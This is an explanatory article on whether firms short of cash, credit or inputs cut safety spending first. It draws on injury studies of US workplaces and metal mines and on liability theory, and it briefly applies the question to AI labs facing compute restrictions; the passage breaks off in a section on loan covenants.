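# Do firms short of resources cut safety spending first, and what would compute limits do to safety at AI labs?

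## What would it mean for a firm to cut safety first?

Safety spending is the money, staff time, equipment or computing power that an organisation uses to lower the chance or severity of harm, including the cost of complying with safety rules. A firm short of cash or supplies has to decide how much safety spending to keep. Economists have studied that decision in factories, mines, airlines and hospitals. Some suspect that firms cut safety spending early, because its benefits arrive slowly and a manager can trim it without anyone noticing for a while. The same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to limit who may buy the chips these companies depend on.

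### What the money buys

Most safety spending pays for routine work such as maintaining machines, replacing worn parts, training new staff, testing alarms and having supervisors check that people follow procedures. Some of it buys safer equipment. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, a study of injuries at US firms, give the example of synthetic fibre hoisting cable, which costs more than steel but recoils less when it breaks. Other measures cost almost nothing to buy but slow production. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. Under a lockout-tagout procedure, workers lock a faulty machine so that nobody can run it before it is repaired. Slower production is an example of what economists call the opportunity cost of safety, which is the output or progress that a firm gives up when it uses people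 and machines for safety instead.

Few researchers have tried to total what firms spend on safety. The Institute for Work & Health's *What do employers spend to protect the health and safety of workers?* uses estimates collected from 334 employers in Ontario, Canada, in 2017. The average was 1,303 Canadian dollars per worker per year, ranging from 584 in arts and recreation to 4,433 in mining. Management and supervision made up 58% of the total, training 22% and protective equipment 14%. The rest went to outside consultants and new capital investment.

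About four fifths of the spending went on supervision and training, which is largely people's time. A firm can cut that time without cancelling any purchases, for example by having supervisors walk the floor less often or by giving new hires half a day of instruction instead of two days. The Ontario figures are also estimates from one knowledgeable person at each employer, and a survey of that kind could easily miss a modest cut from one year to the next.

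Safety spending only partly overlaps with compliance, because a firm may spend more than the law requires or skip some of what it requires. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The refinery was legally required to study the pressure relief system on the tower that overflowed that day, but the study was 13 years overdue, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007), which reports the federal investigation's findings. A rule makes a cut riskier for the manager who orders it only if someone checks that the firm is complying.

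### Three claims in one phrase

"Firms cut safety first" can mean that firms spend less on safety, that the safety share (safety spending as a fraction of all spending) falls, or that firms cut safety before other items. One of these can easily be true when another is not.

Take a firm with a budget of 100, of which 10 is safety spending. It must shrink to 80.

| Safety after the cut | Change in safety | Change in everything else | Safety share | What happened |
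| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −20% | −20% | 10% | Proportional cut |
| 5 | −50% | −17% | 6.25% | Safety cut hardest |
| 9 | −10% | −21% | 11.25% | Safety protected |

Safety spending falls in every row, but its share of the budget rises in the last row because the firm cut everything else by a larger percentage. The elasticity of safety spending is the percentage by which it changes when the total budget changes by one per cent. It is 1 in the proportional case, 2.5 when safety spending drops to 5, and 0.5 when it falls only to 9. Most people who say that safety suffers first mean that this elasticity is above 1.

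The timing of cuts can point the other way. Suppose the firm shrinks over a year. In January it cancels most training, which lowers safety spending to 7, and cuts nothing else. By December it has cut the other items too and restored some of the training, so safety spending ends at 8, the same share of the budget as before the cuts.

Cutting safety in proportion to everything else can still do serious damage, so damage after a cut does not show that managers singled safety out. A firm that cuts both its workforce and its safety spending by a fifth spends as much on safety per worker as before, which may be enough for training or protective gloves. But some hazards do not shrink with the budget. Shortly after BP acquired the Texas City refinery in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries' budgets, which on paper was even-handed. The equipment remained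 as large and dangerous as before, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery went from two control board operators to one in the area where the explosion later happened, and in 2003 gave that operator a third process unit to run.

### Why researchers count injuries

Company accounts rarely show safety spending, so it is hard to compare what firms spent before and after a bad year. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies do not generally track this spending, which leaves no systematic estimates of it. Even safety data more broadly is seldom disclosed. Of 70 large US industrial companies, only about 20% included any in their annual reports for fiscal 2022 or told readers where else to find it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Big Companies Share Scant Worker Safety Data in SEC Filings* (2023).

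Researchers therefore use the injuries, accidents and safety violations that firms or inspectors must record by law. US employers covered by the federal safety law must log any work injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time away from work, restricted duties, or treatment beyond first aid. If injuries rise at firms that lost money but stay flat at similar firms that did not, the firms that lost money are probably running their workplaces less safely than before, which is arguably what matters most to their workers.

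A higher injury rate is still indirect evidence about spending. Injuries can rise because the remaining staff work longer hours or because new hires lack experience, even if the safety budget hasn't changed. A higher rate is also compatible with all three rows of the table, so we can't tell from it whether the safety share fell or whether the firm had already cut its advertising.

Underreporting also distorts injury counts. In Washington State, only about 70% of the workers' compensation claims that belonged in the federal injury survey appeared there, according to *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016), an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A steady undercount would do little harm to comparisons over time, but there is reason to expect that the undercount grows when firms are in trouble, which would do much more. *Are recessions good for workplace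 safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) looked at 16 rich countries and found that non-fatal accident rates fall when unemployment is high, while fatal accident rates show no such cycle. Because minor injuries are easier to hide than deaths, Boone and van Ours concluded that workers report fewer accidents when they fear for their jobs. That fear seems well founded. Using Austrian data, *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, by Boone, van Ours and colleagues, found that workers who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. If the same thing happens inside a single struggling firm, its injury log will understate its injuries. A rise in reported injuries at such a firm would then be fairly convincing evidence that safety had worsened, but a flat count would not be convincing evidence that safety had held steady.

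Chance also affects injury rates. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed incident records from the construction industry. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers per year. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit that record, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Even with seven injuries in 980,000 hours, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.95. The true risk to workers at a firm of this size could double, and the change might not be visible in its injury log. One company's injury record before and after a budget cut is therefore almost worthless as evidence, so the better studies pool thousands of workplaces.

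The same study found no discernible link between a company's injury rate and deaths. The best-known example of the two diverging is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives relied too heavily on injury statistics and focused on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while the safety of the refining process deteriorated. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reached a similar conclusion. According to the panel's statement in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion but misread them. Anyone who used injuries as a proxy for safety spending at the refinery would have misjudged the risk of an explosion.

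Recorded violations have a different weakness, since they depend on what the rules cover and what inspectors see. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm short of money may cut in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule. They were responding to an earlier study that found fewer violations at firms with more debt, which at face value suggests that debt makes workplaces safer.

### What kind of shortage?

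A firm can run short in several ways, and the studies differ in which one they examine.

Some studies look at firms that lose credit or cash. A credit shock is a sudden change, not caused by the firm, in how much lenders will lend or at what rate. It can leave a firm with a financing constraint, meaning it cannot raise money at a reasonable price even for projects that would pay for themselves. Firms with high leverage (debt relative to assets) are more exposed because interest payments already use part of their cash. After such a shock, a firm has the same product and machines but less money to run them.

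Other studies look at what happens when an input, such as fuel, becomes more expensive. The firm may have plenty of money, but it has reason to use less of that input and perhaps to rearrange the rest of its spending. In a budget cut, by contrast, a head office or legislature gives a manager less money, and the manager chooses what to drop. Public hospitals are usually in this position, and BP's refineries were too.

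A change in demand is the easiest to misread because it affects safety in two opposing ways. When customers buy less, a firm loses income, which should leave less for safety. But an hour of production is also worth less, so stopping a machine for repairs costs the firm less. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects in US metal mines. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, even though the mine had more money. When the price rose for a different metal, produced by a sister mine under the same owner, injuries at the first mine fell. The owner could pass along some of the extra cash, and the first mine had no new reason to hurry. Because demand and cash affected injuries in opposite directions, a study that lumps recessions together with bank failures could find that safety improves,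 worsens or doesn't change.

### Comparing with firms that escaped

Cohn and Wardlaw describe the ideal experiment, which would give extra money at random to one of two identical firms and then compare their injury rates. Nobody can run this experiment, so most of the stronger studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in firms hit by a shock with the change in similar firms that escaped it. Suppose injuries per 100 workers rise from 3 to 4 at firms whose bank stopped lending, and from 3 to 3.4 at similar firms with healthy banks. The estimated effect is 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6 injuries per 100 workers.

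The method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a national recession or a new reporting rule. It assumes that without the shock the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to afterwards. Much of the skill lies in finding a good comparison group. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) compares workplaces in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border when one state changed its tax rate, because local economic conditions should hardly differ across the border. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular design of its kind.

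### The question for AI labs

A lab here is a company or unit that develops advanced AI models. Its scarcest input is often compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that it uses to train, study and run those models. Capabilities spending is meant to make models more able or bring them to market sooner. Safety spending includes testing models for dangerous abilities, research on making them behave as intended, and monitoring for misuse. Both kinds of work use the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and paying customers, starting from assumed shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, so any addition to one must come out of the others. Developers use the term "safety tax" for the performance they give up to make a system safe.

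A compute restriction is any rule that makes compute scarcer or more expensive for a lab, such as a tax, a cap or an export control. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on the number of operations a developer may run from caps on the hardware it may own. An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a license for it. US controls on the sale of AI chips to China are the main working example.

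A compute restriction is more like a rise in the price of an input than like any other shortage economists have studied. It doesn't necessarily take money away from the lab. But a lab's safety researchers use compute too, whereas a factory's safety staff don't use its raw materials. So the studies of firms short of credit or cash, though the most plentiful, may not be the most relevant.

Suppose a lab's compute falls from 100 units to 80, and 10 of the original units went to safety. Safety could end up with 8 units, a proportional cut, or it could lose more and keep 5, or lose less and keep 9. The split is even harder to measure here than in the earlier cases. Gan observes that labs do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit it, and researchers do not have decades of injury logs from AI labs to use instead.

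## Why might a firm short of money cut safety, and why might it not?

Economists have found reasons for a firm short of money to cut safety spending, and reasons for it to maintain or even increase that spending. Which reasons apply depends mostly on how the firm became short of money and how large a disaster it could cause.

### Slow returns and expensive money

Suppose a factory can buy a machine guard for $1 million. The guard lasts five years and prevents injuries that would cost the firm $260,000 a year, so it saves $1.3 million in all. Whether it is a good buy depends on the firm's cost of funds, meaning the interest rate it pays on borrowed money or the return it could earn on its own cash elsewhere. To compare a future saving with money spent today, the firm divides the saving by one plus the cost of funds, once for each year it waits.

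Suppose the firm could instead spend the $1 million on a sales campaign that brings in the same $1.3 million, all of it after one year.

| Cost of funds | Value today of the guard's savings | Value today of the campaign's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $1.13m | $1.24m |
| 9.4% | $1.00m | $1.19m |
| 25% | $0.70m | $1.04m |

If money costs the firm 5%, it should both guard the machine and run the campaign. At 25%, it should run only the campaign, even though the machine is just as dangerous. The guard stops paying for itself once money costs more than about 9.4%.

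A firm that might close also values future savings less, even if it can borrow at no interest. If it has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, its owners can expect to collect only 80% of the first year's saving, 64% of the second year's and so on. The guard is then worth $0.70 million to them, the same as at a 25% cost of funds.

This argument applies to projects that pay off slowly, but some safety spending pays off quickly. A supervisor who makes sure workers lock out a faulty machine prevents injuries that same week. Supervision was also the largest item in the Ontario survey of employers, far ahead of new capital investment. Training falls in between, since it pays off for as long as the worker stays. High financing costs also discourage investment in a new factory or a ten-year research programme, and more strongly than they discourage buying the guard. On this argument alone,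 we'd expect a firm to put off buying safety equipment along with its other long-term investments, but not to cut daily supervision.

A different weakness of daily supervision is that its benefits are hard to see. The guard's $260,000 a year might be the average saving from removing a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $26 million. A manager who skips the guard would then have a 95% chance of avoiding the accident for all five years. The $1 million saved appears in this year's accounts, and the next five years' accounts probably won't show that skipping the guard was a mistake. The same goes for inspections and drills. This is true at rich firms too, but a manager under orders to find savings will look for items that nobody will miss by the end of the year.

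### Harm the firm cannot pay for

The guard example assumed that the firm would pay for its accidents, but it may not be able to. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties that are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. In the paper's example, someone with assets of $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, and so will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

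Suppose a small firm has $30,000, and a precaution that takes $4,000 worth of the owner's time would lower the chance of a $100,000 accident from 15% to 5%. The expected harm would fall by $10,000, so the precaution is well worth taking. But the firm can't lose more than the $30,000 it has, so the owner expects to save only a tenth of that, or $3,000, and doesn't take the precaution. The owner would take it if the firm had more than $40,000. A firm that had $60,000 and lost half of it in a bad year would therefore take the precaution before the loss and drop it afterwards.

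Shavell proves the general result that under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes, a firm with very few assets takes no care. Above that level, care increases with assets. Limited assets also encourage firms to take on dangerous activities. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A negligence rule can reduce the problem because a firm that took proper care owes nothing. The owner with $30,000 can now spend $4,000 worth of time on the precaution and avoid liability, or skip it and face a 15% chance of losing $30,000. Taking the precaution is cheaper, since the expected loss from skipping it is $4,500. With less than about $26,700, however, the owner would have too little to lose and would again skip the precaution.

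Insurance is only a limited remedy. If the firm with $30,000 bought full cover, seven tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it may reasonably choose not to insure. If it does insure, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily verify that a firm has installed a safety device and set the premium accordingly. Judging how well a utility trains the people who run its reactor is much harder, so an insured utility has less reason to train them.

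The limited liability argument fits small firms in dangerous trades, and firms of any size whose worst accident would cost more than they own. Limited liability gives most firms no reason to neglect loose handrails, because an ordinary injury, such as a broken wrist, costs little compared with their assets. It also can't explain the explosion at Texas City, because BP was rich enough to pay for the damage.

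### Why a nearly bankrupt firm might spend more

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but no money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, looked at care that costs money and found that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much.

In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain why the owners of a firm that can't pay full damages don't bear the whole cost of its care. If the firm spends a dollar on care and the accident happens anyway, it has one dollar less to pay its victims. With an accident probability of p, that dollar therefore costs the owners only 1 − p dollars on average. The victims, who become the firm's creditors once a court awards them damages, bear the rest.

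Suppose a firm has $95,000 and a 50% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A $22,000 precaution would lower that chance to 30%, reducing expected harm by $20,000, which is less than the precaution costs. The owners would still buy it because it lowers their own expected loss. Without it, they expect to lose half of the $95,000, or $47,500. With it, they spend $22,000 and have a 30% chance of losing the remaining $73,000, for a total expected loss of $43,900.

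That example needed a very likely accident. Once the owners have taken the ideal level of care, they will want to take more only if their remaining money would cover more than a fraction 1 − p of the harm. If an accident has a 1% probability, they must be able to pay over 99% of the damage, and the victims in effect contribute one cent of each dollar spent on care. Most industrial disasters are rarer than that. Beard's logic is sound, but for rare disasters it hardly changes Shavell's conclusion. Miceli and Segerson find that the poorest firms still take too little care in both models. They also show that costly lawsuits can distort care further, since a firm may spend so much on care that it has too little left to be worth suing.

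The kind of precaution also matters. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find that such firms overspend only on measures that make accidents less likely. Suppose sprinklers would reduce the damage from a fire from $100,000 to $60,000. A firm with $30,000 loses everything in either case, so the sprinklers save it nothing. It may drop such measures entirely and spend more on preventing fires, possibly more than is ideal. A very poor firm may skimp on prevention too, because it lacks the money.

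This would be hard to spot in the injury records most researchers use. A nearly bankrupt firm that keeps up its maintenance but lets its sprinklers decay might have fewer accidents than before, but its worst accidents might become more destructive.

### Debt and wasteful managers

So far we have assumed that the firm acts in its owners' interest. But managers have their own interests, as Jensen (1986) observes in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. They gain power, and usually higher pay, when their firm grows, so they tend to expand it past the point where expansion is profitable. This is easiest when the firm has free cash flow, the cash left after it has funded every project worth funding.

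Debt takes spare cash away from managers. Managers who promise higher dividends can break the promise later, but if they miss an interest payment, lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, leaving oil companies with more cash than they could use well. They kept spending on exploration and development, although by one set of estimates each dollar spent in the early 1980s produced oil and gas worth at most 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Takeovers, and the threat of them, later pushed several companies to borrow heavily, pay out cash to shareholders and cut exploration.

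Jensen does not discuss safety, but his argument applies to it fairly directly. If a firm is wasting money, it can cut the waste when money gets short. An oil company, for example, can sell its office-equipment business before it cuts refinery maintenance. A firm with large interest payments also has more reason to fear an accident that would stop production for three months. The earlier study that Cohn and Wardlaw were answering, which found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, fits this view.

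But the argument has limits. Jensen himself expects debt to matter less for fast-growing firms that have plenty of profitable projects and no spare cash, and most for firms that need to shrink. Lenders notice a missed payment at once but rarely hear about a skipped inspection, so a manager under pressure from them has reason to save money where they are unlikely to see it. Safety spending can also be hard to tell from waste. A refinery's second control board operator, for example, probably looks unnecessary on most days.

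### The cost of stopping work

All of these arguments concern the price of money or who bears a loss. They leave out the opportunity cost of safety, which changes with demand for the firm's product. Charles and colleagues built a model that includes both money and lost production. In it, the number of accidents A at a firm depends on output q, training T and safety equipment E:

A = A(q, T(q), E)

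Accidents rise with output at an increasing rate. To produce more ore, a mine has to dig deeper or enter less stable ground. Training and equipment both reduce accidents. In the model, training, T(q), falls as output rises because workers in a classroom are not producing anything.

The firm chooses its output and equipment to make the following as large as possible:

p·q − κ·A − R·E

Here p is the price of the product and κ (kappa) is what each accident costs the firm, for instance through higher insurance premiums, bad publicity or the extra wages workers want for dangerous jobs. R is the cost of renting a unit of safety equipment, which depends on the firm's finances. A firm whose product sells at a high price looks like a safer borrower, so its R is lower.

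The firm keeps raising output until the price of one more unit just covers the cost of the extra accidents, including those that happen because workers had less training. It keeps adding equipment until one more unit would save only as much in accident costs as it costs to rent. When the price of the product rises, accidents change by the sum of three terms:

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)·(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)·(dT/dq)·(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)·(dE/dp)

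| Term | What the firm does when the price rises | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Produces more, in more dangerous conditions | Rise |
| Training | Takes workers out of training to produce | Rise |
| Equipment | Buys more, because it can borrow more cheaply | Fall |

Accidents could rise or fall overall. If the firm's finances improve for another reason, such as a new loan, and the price of its product stays the same, the firm has no reason to produce more or train less. Only the equipment term remains, so accidents fall. The model therefore implies that a firm becomes more dangerous when it loses credit, but may become safer when it loses customers.

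The prediction about credit assumes that output, training and equipment affect accidents independently. Charles and colleagues show that without this assumption, more cash could raise accidents, because better equipment may make fast production less dangerous and the firm might respond by producing faster. They think this is unlikely to matter much in practice, because studies of firms' finances have generally found fewer injuries where finances improve.

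### Sixteen metals

The same researchers tested the model on US metal mines, using quarterly prices for 16 metals and ores between 1983 and 2015. Mining suits the test because world markets set these prices and no single American mine can move them. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's supply of each metal in the data except molybdenum. Many price changes also had causes unrelated to American mines. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad to raise hard currency, and the world price fell. Every US mine must report its injuries and working hours each quarter, and federal inspectors visit regularly.

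The researchers compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes seasonal patterns, and measured how outcomes changed after the price of a mine's own metal moved. Along with the 0.15% increase in injuries per full-time worker, a 1% price rise brought 0.33% more working hours and 0.13% more safety violations. Violations that inspectors blamed on a high degree of negligence by the operator rose by 0.05%. The mines were earning more at the time, so a lack of money can't explain these increases. Prices in later quarters had no effect on current injuries, as one would expect if price changes were the cause.

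When prices rose by 1%, injuries rose by about 0.11% at surface mines and 0.19% at underground mines, although the difference is only marginally significant. The larger increase underground fits the model, because the planned edges of an open pit limit how far a surface mine can expand, while an underground mine can tunnel into ground that was not worth mining at a lower price.

Hiring beginners doesn't fully explain the rise in injuries at the mines, although new workers get hurt more often. Injuries rose by 0.15% among people with less than six months at the mine, but they also rose by about 0.05% among longer-serving workers. Tiredness from long hours doesn't fully explain the rise either, since falls and injuries from contact with machinery also increased.

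A more serious worry is that workers may feel freer to report an injury when their jobs are secure. Charles and colleagues therefore looked separately at severe injuries, those that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work. These rose by about 0.05%, a third of the rise in all injuries per worker. So reporting could explain some of the increase, but not all of it.

The estimates also seem inconsistent. Total injuries rose by 0.14% and hours by 0.33%, which would imply fewer injuries per hour, yet the estimate for injuries per worker rose by 0.15%. The mismatch probably comes from the many quarters in which a mine had no injuries. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a small amount to the figures before analysing them, which can shift the results. The 0.15% estimate is therefore less certain than it looks. Violations are a useful second measure, although there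 is also more for an inspector to find at a busier mine.

The sister-mine comparison, which isolates the effect of cash, covered 336 mines whose owners also had mines producing a different metal. When the average price of the metals from a mine's sister mines rose by 1%, injuries at that mine fell by 0.021%.

That is about a sixth of the opposite effect from the mine's own price, but the two sizes aren't comparable because nobody knows how much cash reached the first mine, and it may have been very little. The direction of the effect is more informative, and it held up in two checks. Counting only sister mines in other counties gave almost the same result, which makes it unlikely that owners were just moving workers between sites. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the owner did not produce had no effect.

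A higher metal price should do more to relieve a shortage of money at mines whose owners have no other mine bringing in cash. Injuries at these mines rose by 0.075% for each 1% increase in the price of their metal, compared with 0.164% at mines in larger groups. The model predicts this pattern, though a gap this size could plausibly be due to chance.

### Booms and slumps

The two effects help to explain why workplaces often look more dangerous when the economy is doing well. Robinson and Shor (1989) studied California from 1953 to 1985 and found that disabling work injuries rose sharply during upswings, when firms hired inexperienced people and sped up production. Asfaw, Pana-Cryan and Rosa (2011), in *The business cycle and the incidence of workplace injuries*, linked booms to higher injury rates across the United States. Injuries should be lowest in booms if firms cut safety mainly because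 they lack money, but booms are also when stopping work is most expensive.

Deaths in the whole population have followed a similar pattern. *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (Ruhm, 2000) found that total deaths, and deaths from eight of the ten causes it examined, rise in good times. In its US data for 1972 to 1991, a one percentage point rise in unemployment went with 0.5% fewer deaths overall and 3.0% fewer deaths in motor vehicle accidents. Most of these people did not die at work, so this supports the mining results less directly than Charles and colleagues suggest. *Recessions, Healthy No More?* (Ruhm, 2013) later extended the data to 2009 and found that total deaths had become essentially unrelated to the state of the economy, although transport deaths still rose in good times.

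Deaths at work give less support to the idea that booms are dangerous. Boone and van Ours found no link between these deaths and the business cycle. In the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, work deaths rose with unemployment between 2007 and 2018, according to *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality*. The study suggests that employers in a slump may be less able to deal with hazards, and that workers who fear for their jobs may be less willing to point them out or to refuse unsafe work. One province over twelve years is a small sample, but both explanations are plausible, and the first involves the same shortage of money as the sister-mine results.

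Recessions combine these pressures in different proportions in different places, so it makes sense that studies of whole economies disagree. For a single firm, whether injuries rise or fall depends on the kind of shock. If a bank withdraws a mine's credit while metal prices hold steady, the mine has as much reason to produce as before but less money for equipment, so we should expect more injuries. If the price of its metal falls, the mine also has less money, but it has less reason to hurry, and in the American data injuries went down. To predict what a shortage will do to safety, including a shortage of chips at an AI lab, we first need to know whether it also changes what an hour of production is worth.

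## Do workers get hurt more often when firms lose cash or credit?

Most of the American evidence suggests that workers get hurt more often when firms lose cash or credit. Injury rates rise by a few per cent when a firm takes on a lot of debt or loses cash, and other studies find larger increases in injuries or safety violations when lenders or the stock market put pressure on managers. Two studies of indebted firms suggest the opposite, and one of these was written partly by the same researchers who produced the main result.

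### Debt at 25,000 workplaces

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury logs that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects in a survey of hundreds of thousands of workplaces a year. They used employers' tax numbers to match workplaces to their parent companies' accounts. Their sample covered about 25,000 workplaces at 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009, excluding financial firms and regulated utilities. The average workplace had 353 employees and recorded about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

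Dangerous workplaces may have indebted owners for reasons other than a shortage of money. A foundry, for example, is more dangerous than an office, and its machines are also good collateral for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, checking whether injuries rose above its own baseline rate (an establishment fixed effect) after the owner took on more debt. They also controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year. The comparison requires at least two years of data, and the bureau had surveyed only 7,918 of the workplaces more than once.

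When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. At a workplace of average size and danger, which has about 15 injuries a year, that means slightly less than one extra injury. The increase was 7.7% in industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery. Injuries that led to at least one missed day of work were 6.5% higher across all industries. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that even the 5.6% increase is larger than the change in injuries that earlier research found when a plant unionises, or when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, inspects it and imposes a penalty.

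The paper's introduction gives these increases in percentage points, but the calculations show they are percentages of the average injury rate. That rate is about four injuries per 100 workers, so a rise of 5.6 percentage points would more than double it.

The timing fits the idea that debt affects safety. Injuries were linked to a company's debt one and two years earlier, but not to its debt in later years. If accidents had drained companies' cash and forced them to borrow, debt should have risen after the injuries.

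The results for cash are weaker. Companies with one standard deviation more cash in hand had 6% fewer injuries, and those with one standard deviation more cash flow, the money coming in from their business, had 3% fewer. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, they found it was not measurably safer in years when its owner had more of either.

Perhaps well-run companies are both profitable and safe, and the cash itself makes no difference. Good years for cash may also often be busy years, and busy years brought more injuries in American metal mines, so the effects of extra money and extra work may cancel out. But Cohn and Wardlaw adjusted for sales and hours per worker, which should have removed at least part of the effect of a busy year. Their cash result still counts against the idea that firms neglect safety simply because they run low on money.

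The debt result has some support from outside the United States. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2015 working paper by Nie and Zhao, which found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt.

### A tax holiday, a credit crunch and an oil boom

Because companies choose how much to borrow, debt and injuries can rise together even if neither causes the other. A new chief executive, for example, might borrow heavily and also run the plants badly. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they matched exposed workplaces with similar unexposed ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

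| Event | Exposed workplaces | Injuries compared with the matched group | Scaled to one standard deviation of cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 tax holiday | 949 whose owners had foreign profits | About 2% lower | 8.7% lower |
| 2007–08 credit crunch | 575 whose owners had a lot of debt falling due | About 3% higher | 11.9% higher |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | 150 outside oil production, owned by oil companies | About 2% lower when the oil price doubles | 8.4% lower |

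The tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home once at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw compared injuries in 2002 and 2003 with those in 2005 and 2006. Before the holiday, injury rates in the two groups had moved almost in parallel, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the three. But the estimate is imprecise. It only just passes a loose test of statistical significance, and in one version of the analysis it fails when Cohn and Wardlaw match workplaces within the same industry. They found no sign that companies had used the money to shift jobs towards safer workplaces.

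The second event comes closest to a pure credit shock. Lending seized up in August 2007, and companies that had to repay a lot of debt in the following year could not easily replace it. They had mostly set the repayment dates long before anyone expected a crisis. But this event also has the worst comparison group. About 59% of the exposed workplaces were in consumer industries, against 21% of the matched ones, and injury rates in the two groups had been moving differently before the crisis began. Cohn and Wardlaw redid the matching 12 times, each time on a different characteristic, including the earlier trend in injuries. The exposed workplaces did worse every time, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12. These results only partly make up for the poor comparison group, because matching on one characteristic can leave the groups unequal in all the others. There was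 also no clear rise in injuries that made workers miss a day of work.

The oil test uses the same idea as the comparison of sister mines. Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. When the price is high, an oil company has more cash to spend on its other businesses. The test works only if the oil price affects those businesses through the owner's cash alone, which would be doubtful for a refinery or a chemical plant. It also covers only 19 companies.

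To make the three events comparable, the last column of the table gives the estimated change in injuries if cash flow moved by one standard deviation, or about 15% of a company's assets. These figures rest on guesses about how much cash each company gained or lost, which nobody observed. For the credit crunch, Cohn and Wardlaw assumed that companies could not refinance any debt that fell due. If some did refinance, the real loss of cash was smaller and each lost dollar did more harm than the estimate implies. The 11.9% figure looks a little high, since Cohn and Wardlaw's main estimate works out to about 9%.

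Each test has an obvious weakness, but the weaknesses differ. The three events affected mostly different companies, so a single hidden cause could not easily explain all three results. Injuries also responded more strongly at companies with more debt in both tests where Cohn and Wardlaw could check this, the tax holiday and the oil price. That makes sense if money matters, because extra cash should make the most difference at a company that can't easily borrow. However, the actual changes were small, at about 2% or 3% of injuries.

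### What injuries cost the firm

A company tends to lose market value when its injury rate rises. Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies' market values with their injury rates in the previous year. When the injury rate was one standard deviation higher, market value was lower by an amount equal to 6.1% of the company's assets. They describe this as 6.1% of firm value, but the average company in their data was worth about 1.7 times its assets, so the loss was closer to 4% of its value. Injuries in the following year had no link with current value, which makes it less likely that falling value was causing the injuries.

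From this they estimated that one injury costs about $99,000. The figure includes lost production and insurance, but a large part of it is probably the higher pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Earlier research estimated that extra pay alone at $50,000 to $300,000 per injury, in 2005 dollars. Cohn and Wardlaw are cautious about their estimate, partly because bad managers can both lower a company's value and cause more injuries.

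If the figure is even roughly right, many of the cuts that lead to injuries cost a company more than they save over several years, though a company that can't borrow may make them anyway.

### Breaking a loan condition

Most business loans come with conditions called covenants. A borrower might promise to keep its net worth above $50 million, or to hold enough short-term assets to cover its short-term debts. If it breaks the promise, even by a dollar, the lender may demand early repayment. Lenders rarely do this, and more often waive the breach or renegotiate the loan, perhaps with a higher interest rate or a smaller credit line. About 40% of companies with debt break a covenant at some point, and most of them do not go bankrupt.

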